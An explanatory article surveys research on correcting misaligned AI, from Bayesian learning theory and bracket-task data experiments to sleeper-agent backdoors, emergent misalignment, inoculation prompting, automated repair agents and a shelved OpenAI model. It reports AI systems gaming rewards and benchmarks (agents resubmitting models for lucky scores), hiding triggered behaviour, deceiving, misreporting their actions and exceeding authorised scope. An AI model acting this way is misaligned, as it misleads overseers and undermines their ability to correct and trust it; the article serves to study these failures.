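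Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a theory of Bayesian learning to explain why a simpler, wrong solution can win. Suppose the intended solution's average loss is lower by $\Delta\ell$, but its complexity, in a technical sense, is higher by $\Delta\lambda$. After $n$ examples, the odds in favour of the simple solution are roughly

$$\log\frac{P(\text{simple})}{P(\text{intended})}\approx\Delta\lambda\,\log n-n\,\Delta\ell$$

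With invented values of $\Delta\lambda=10$ and $\Delta\ell=0.001$, the simple solution is preferred until there are about 117,000 examples. If the two solutions differ only in situations that are ten times rarer, $\Delta\ell$ falls to 0.0001 and the threshold rises to about 1.4 million. If they never differ on the training data, $\Delta\ell$ is zero, and more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simple solution. Ordinary training doesn't follow this theory exactly, though Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a small experiment in which training behaved similarly.

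Adding data without knowing its effect on the network can therefore backfire. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) returned to the bracket task and estimated how each training string affected the complexity of the counting and nesting solutions. They then made two sets of near misses and trained 100 new networks with each. Every new string was labelled correctly, and counting and nesting gave the same answer on all of them.

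| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted kind of string |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With added strings that are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets | 0.4% |
| With added strings that have nearly equal numbers of brackets but often close too early | 49.7% |

An engineer who wanted the networks to learn nesting might well have added the almost-nested strings as useful hard cases. In the experiment, these strings made all 100 networks count instead. According to Wang and Murfet, the strings made the nesting solution more complex but hardly affected the counting solution.

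The improvement in the last row shows that informed use of data can also steer a network towards the intended rule. The same researchers used a related method on a language model with 3 million parameters. By giving certain words more or less weight in training, they sped up or almost entirely prevented the formation of a circuit that continues repeated phrases. But this is far from precise control of a large model. Even the better bracket data left average accuracy at about half, and it worked mainly by making nesting simpler, although Wang and Murfet had intended it to make counting more complex.

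A much easier way to repair the bracket networks is to add some of the omitted strings with the right labels. Counting would then produce errors in training, and gradient descent would steer the networks away from it. A data engine would add such strings as soon as one of the networks made a visible mistake in use. Underdetermination is therefore most dangerous when nobody knows which situations would distinguish the intended rule from the others, or when the first such situation causes a disaster.

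The argument also doesn't show that training will find a dangerous solution. Some researchers have argued that AI systems will probably scheme, meaning that they will behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later, because far more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* argues that this counting argument provides almost no evidence. The number of solutions that fit the data doesn't determine how likely training is to find each one. For example, most solutions that perfectly fit a set of photographs would give useless answers on new ones, yet trained networks usually do well on new photographs.

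### When failures are hidden or irreversible

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They answer with the history of steam engines, which practical engineers developed before anyone had a good theory of heat. As engineers raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led governments to investigate, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. Trial and error also requires that people notice failures and that enough of them survive to fix the design, as was the case with boiler explosions.

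Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when a data engine would be enough. If it would take many bad decisions to do serious harm, developers can train a system on the situations it actually meets without anticipating unusual ones, because they can correct bad behaviour before it adds up to anything irreversible. They still need a good way to judge each decision, and the AI systems must be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or to seize resources from people. Christiano proposed solving this low-stakes case first because it is easier, and many current uses of AI probably come close to it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with high-stakes situations, where a single action can be catastrophic and good average performance is not enough.

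The number of patches matters much more when some failures are irreversible. Suppose developers add each patch after one failure, and each failure has a 5% chance of being irreversible. The chance of getting through 7, 15 or 31 failures without an irreversible one is then about 70%, 46% or 20%. If the system generalises from its patches, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table, it fails only 3, 4 or 5 times, and the chances rise to about 86%, 81% and 77%. Generalising helps a lot, but even five failures with that risk would be too many for a system that could do enormous damage.

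Developers can only patch failures they notice, and a more capable system may make mistakes that look right to the people checking it. If training penalises only the errors that checkers catch, the remaining ones will tend to be harder to catch. In reinforcement learning, the system's own actions also help determine which situations end up in its training data, so a system that avoided the situations in which it behaves badly would supply no examples of them.

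A scheming system would deliberately hide its failures, but David Wheaton considers this very unlikely in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. He identifies four properties a system would need before it deceived its developers, including long-term goals and an awareness of its own situation. Wheaton argues that these two are very unlikely to appear in the first stage of training, and that later training would probably not produce the properties in a dangerous order. If a system learned what its developers wanted before it acquired long-term goals of its own, it might have nothing to hide. His conclusion could change if developers reward success on long tasks from early in training.

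### Ignorance, or pressure against the correction

Greater capability may also make corrections more effective. Pope points to experiments in which language models with more initial training generalized more broadly from the same examples, while models with less training relied on superficial patterns. A very capable cleaning robot would correctly interpret what its owner said about the vase. Anthropic has reported that a training fix for an alignment failure remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger.

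Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that understanding a correction is different from acting on it. The AI in the heroin story could know exactly why its programmers object and still plan the advertising campaign, because its score measures happiness, not their approval. Better understanding would also help it find the gaps in their rules.

Much of the disagreement is about why a system fails. It may lack information about what people want, or misclassify the situation it is in. In that case more examples can help, and a more capable system will usually need fewer of them. But the system, or the process that trains it, may instead be optimising for something that the correction obstructs. A more capable system will then be better at getting around the correction.

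The two explanations predict different effects of a correction on failures that nobody has corrected yet. If a network fails to recognise stop signs behind branches because it has seen too few of them, training it on more should reduce its errors on signs behind vans or leave them unchanged. In the toy example, the system optimises a score, so forbidding the option that scores 10 makes it pick the one that scores 9, which it had never picked before. A rise in similar bad behaviour after a correction is therefore a sign of optimisation, but developers can use this sign only if they can see the new behaviour.

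Failures caused by gaps in what a system has learned can also be hard to fix. KataGo's objective did not reward losing a ring of stones, yet the program stayed vulnerable after every repair. Fixing such a failure may still require a different objective, a different architecture or much better chosen data.

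## What have experiments on misaligned language models shown?

Researchers can test some of these arguments by deliberately making a language model misbehave, trying to repair it, and measuring how much misbehaviour remains. They can also compare repairs that add examples of good behaviour with repairs that change what the model learns from its training. Both kinds have worked in some experiments, but some repairs of each kind have failed outside the situations used to develop them.

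### A hidden behaviour that survived safety training

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to follow a harmful strategy when the prompt contained a particular trigger and to behave well otherwise. Such a model might normally write secure code but add a security hole whenever a request includes a certain phrase. The harmful behaviour could persist even after the researchers tried to remove it with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training.

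Let $q$ be the share of safety-training prompts that contain the trigger. The average loss is then

$$(1-q)\,L_{\text{ordinary}}+q\,L_{\text{trigger}}$$

If no training prompt includes the trigger, $q$ is zero, the harmful behaviour adds nothing to the loss, and gradient descent doesn't correct it. The bracket-counting networks kept the wrong rule for the same reason. Adding triggered prompts with good answers would make the behaviour increase the loss, but developers who had not planted the trigger wouldn't know which trigger to include.

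Adversarial training is supposed to find prompts that trigger a model's bad behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better instead. This could happen if a model at first also reacts to phrases that resemble its trigger. Training against those reactions would teach it to respond only to the exact phrase, so developers would see fewer failures even though the original one remains.

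*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that accidental deception would be considerably harder to remove, since Hubinger and colleagues knew what they were looking for. But a behaviour with one exact trigger is unusually easy for safety training to miss, while an accidental fault may show up in many ordinary conversations, where safety training would encounter it. Their experiment shows that standard training can leave a hidden behaviour in place, but it does not show how often training creates one.

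### When bad code leads to bad answers about everything else

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security holes, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, according to *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026).

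OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measured how much bad training data it takes to cause broad misalignment. In datasets of 6,000 examples, it appeared once the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. An internal feature linked to a misaligned persona became active at 5%, before the model misbehaved in any test, so checking activations gave an earlier warning than reading answers.

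The misalignment was also quick to reverse. *Correct, Don't Delete* describes how a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code recovered within 35 steps of retraining on either secure code or correct health advice. The health advice contained no code, so retraining on new data alone had fixed failures that the data did not cover. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The OpenAI paper suggests that the health advice mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, while secure code did more to reverse the original training.

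The advice may not have mattered much. *Correct, Don't Delete* summarises results from Tennant and colleagues, who also reversed emergent misalignment with questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They found that the model's alignment recovered along with its general ability. Training on bad examples may therefore do some general damage that many kinds of sound training can repair.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how quick and permanent such repairs are. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the content, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. These experiments were separate from the one on GPT-4o, so they don't show that its repair in 35 steps was illusory.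 They do suggest that the repair doesn't last through further training, at least if that training contains bad examples.

### Learning something else from the same examples

Researchers have also kept the bad examples and changed what the model learns from them. In ordinary fine-tuning on an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\sum_t\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

so training makes every token of the answer more likely, however harmful the answer is. In distillation, a second model, the teacher, reads the same text and gives a probability $q$ to every token $v$ that could come next. The student learns to match those probabilities, in a common version by minimising

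$$-\sum_t\sum_v q(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose an unsafe answer contains the sentence "It is safe to take twenty tablets". A well-behaved teacher model gives "twenty" a low probability after "safe to take", and the student model learns to do the same.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an aligned teacher to retrain misaligned students on 800 of the unsafe prompts and answers that had made them misaligned. Their misalignment fell to nearly zero. This is unusually clean evidence that the training target can matter more than the examples. However, the method requires an aligned teacher, much as the image data that made ordinary networks more robust required a network that was already robust.

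Inoculation prompting, which Goodfire also tried in its goblin experiment, only requires temporarily adding a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed after training.

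Tan and colleagues think it works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. If a model gives a token probability $p$, one training example pushes up that token's score in proportion to

$$1-p$$

As an invented example, an unwanted token might have a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, so the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.1. The same idea explains an earlier finding that training on insecure code did less harm when the prompt said the code was for teaching. Inoculation during the harmful training also helped against planted triggers like Hubinger's, but it isn't a way to remove a trigger later.

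In November 2025, Anthropic tested inoculation in a more realistic setting by studying reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. A model that learned to do this on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training also began to misbehave in other ways. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Preventing the hacks worked, but that requires developers to find the flaws first. To inoculate the model, Anthropic told it in the training prompts that hacking was acceptable, so it could learn to hack without learning that it was the kind of model that breaks rules. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this reduced misalignment by 75–90%.

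Inoculation doesn't stop the hacking itself, and a later prompt that resembles the instruction may bring the trait back. *Inoculation Adapters* proposes inducing the trait during training with extra weights instead of a prompt, partly to leave fewer such backdoors. The basic version of this method strongly suppressed the unwanted trait, but the model also learned less of what it was supposed to.

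In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI instead trained models to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. Covert actions became much rarer, even in situations unlike those in training, but did not disappear. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

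### Ten failures and 1,601 attempted repairs

Most of these experiments compared a few repairs that people had chosen in advance. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used AI agents to search for repairs. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten failures, one at a time, in open models with two to seven billion parameters. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help.

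For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods and trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt. They could change the data, the objective or the model's internal activity, but could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions. A separate evaluator scored each trained model on three to five public benchmarks and rejected any whose general ability fell significantly.

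If the untrained model scores $s_b^0$ on benchmark $b$ and the repaired one scores $s_b$, the repair closes a share $c_b$ of the gap to a perfect score. The overall result for $m$ benchmarks is the geometric mean $C$:

$$c_b=\frac{s_b-s_b^0}{1-s_b^0},\qquad C=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{m}c_b\Big)^{1/m}$$

Improving from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third scores zero overall, so the agents gained nothing from fixing only one version of a failure.

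| Failure | What the model did wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a substitute for what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Stated something it knew to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Followed instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answered a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
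| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of up to 221 attempts on noisy tests. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison wasn't equal, though, because each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas.

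### Which repairs won

Over half of the 1,601 proposed methods (56%) used supervised fine-tuning. Another 28% used preference optimisation, which compares a good answer $y_w$ with a bad one $y_l$. With $\pi_0$ for the untrained model and $\pi_\theta$ for the one in training, its most common loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

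where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ controls how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one, whereas supervised fine-tuning never uses the bad answer. The agents used preference optimisation for 95% of their methods against power seeking. Against jailbreaks, they combined safety training with edits to the internal direction linked to refusing.

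The best repair for deception relied mainly on carefully designed training data. The target model, Gemma-2-2B, could correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but when given a passage that called Sydney the capital, it would continue without correcting the mistake. The winning agent built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. It trained the model to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, taking the facts from the model's own answers. The pairing kept the model from simply learning to contradict whatever it read.

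This repair used 2,000 to 2,600 examples and the ordinary next-token loss, but changed only the attention layers' weights. It used data to target a cause, the model's failure to distinguish true premises from false ones.

The best method for reducing sycophancy combined changes to the training data, the training objective and the model's internals. The agent steered a copy of the model away from flattery, which Anthropic says produced cleaner training examples. It then trained the model to match this copy, so the finished model needs no steering when people use it.

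### Was it the data or the objective?

Chen and colleagues tested this directly for sycophancy by repeating the search under tighter rules. The table gives the share of the gap closed by the best method in each search, overall and on two of the benchmarks. The feedback benchmark measures whether a model flatters users about their work, and the disputes benchmark uses people's accounts of personal conflicts.

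| What the agents could change | Overall | Feedback | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the choice of public examples | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Any training examples | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| Any examples, plus a loss for matching a copy of the model | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data. Allowing one new loss quadrupled the overall score, while free choice of examples achieved very little. But the overall score exaggerates the contrast because it is a geometric mean, so a weak result on any one benchmark lowers it sharply. On the feedback benchmark alone, choosing public examples closed 41% of the gap, compared with 67.7% for the unrestricted search. Chen and colleagues ran each set of rules only once, on one model and one failure, and they call the result a case study.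 They didn't check these restricted repairs on held-out tests.

The deception repair is a counterexample, because it closed 82% of the gap with an ordinary loss. Another is the experiment on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had about 60 hours to correct all ten failures and could only create training data. Its best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Examples alone therefore achieved a lot, although Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same audit that produced these scores, which inflates its result, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some training on alignment-related data.

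For most failures, the methods that worked better did not use larger training sets than the others tried on the same failure. Power seeking was the clear exception, where the lowest-scoring tenth of methods used an average of 286 examples and the highest-scoring tenth used an average of 530.

The variety of failures that the agents had to fix made a large difference. When one team worked on a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on one of them. Three teams working on a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem. Their best methods improved results on the benchmark they worked on, but on average barely changed them on three others.

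These agents could change the objective, but they still produced patches. Access to a better objective is therefore not enough if repairs are tested on only one version of the failure. A data engine that collects varied examples of a failure addresses this problem, as does Mobileye's method of testing a hypothesis on freshly retrieved clips.

### How well the repairs held up

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a held-out benchmark that the agents had never used. The methods also worked when Chen and colleagues applied them from scratch to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is useful for a company that trains a new model every few months. But Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, so their results don't show whether a repaired model stays repaired.

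They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and tries to bring out bad behaviour. A judge scores the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to the safest possible result. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, even though the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did as well on Petri as the top-ranked method. Past a certain point, better benchmark results apparently did not reduce deception in new situations.

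The repairs also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop alone could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably isn't. The check for lost abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Repairing one failure did not generally make others worse. In two further experiments, agents spent a week improving larger models on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for a 72-billion-parameter model. About a third of the attempts on the smaller model improved all ten behaviours. Reducing harmful behaviour conflicted instead with helpfulness. The highest-scoring attempt on the smaller model got 48.02 on a combined safety measure, more than twice the 21.61 of the best accepted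 attempt, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests.

Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score. Others made training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of these attempts became a winning method. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents, so it may share some of their blind spots.

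Chen and colleagues first titled their work *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "Reliably" and limited the title to "Well-characterized" failures, meaning those with good tests. An agent can't search for a repair to a failure that nobody can measure or that is too rare to appear in a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when people can't easily check automated research, it may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe.

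### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

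The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is done. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within what it is allowed to do. Perhaps training rewarded persistence and the model learned to keep going even when that meant exceeding its permitted scope, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

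If that is the cause, a reward for good behaviour will work only if the people or programs that assign it can detect bad behaviour. Suppose that going beyond its permissions raises a model's chance of earning a reward of 1 by $\Delta$, and that graders notice with probability $d$ and then subtract a penalty $\lambda$. Training will still favour going too far whenever

$$\Delta>d\,\lambda$$

With invented values of $\Delta=0.2$, $d=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, breaking the rules adds 0.2 to the expected reward and subtracts only 0.1. Tripling the penalty would make breaking the rules a net loss, but might also make the model give up too early on tasks it was allowed to finish. A model that misreports its actions lowers $d$, so the two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra could reinforce each other.

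OpenAI plans to keep the same base model, investigate the root cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Keeping the base model suggests that the company expects to correct the fault in later training. It announced this remedy before it had found the cause, and has not said whether it will change the rewards that produced the fault or add new ones.
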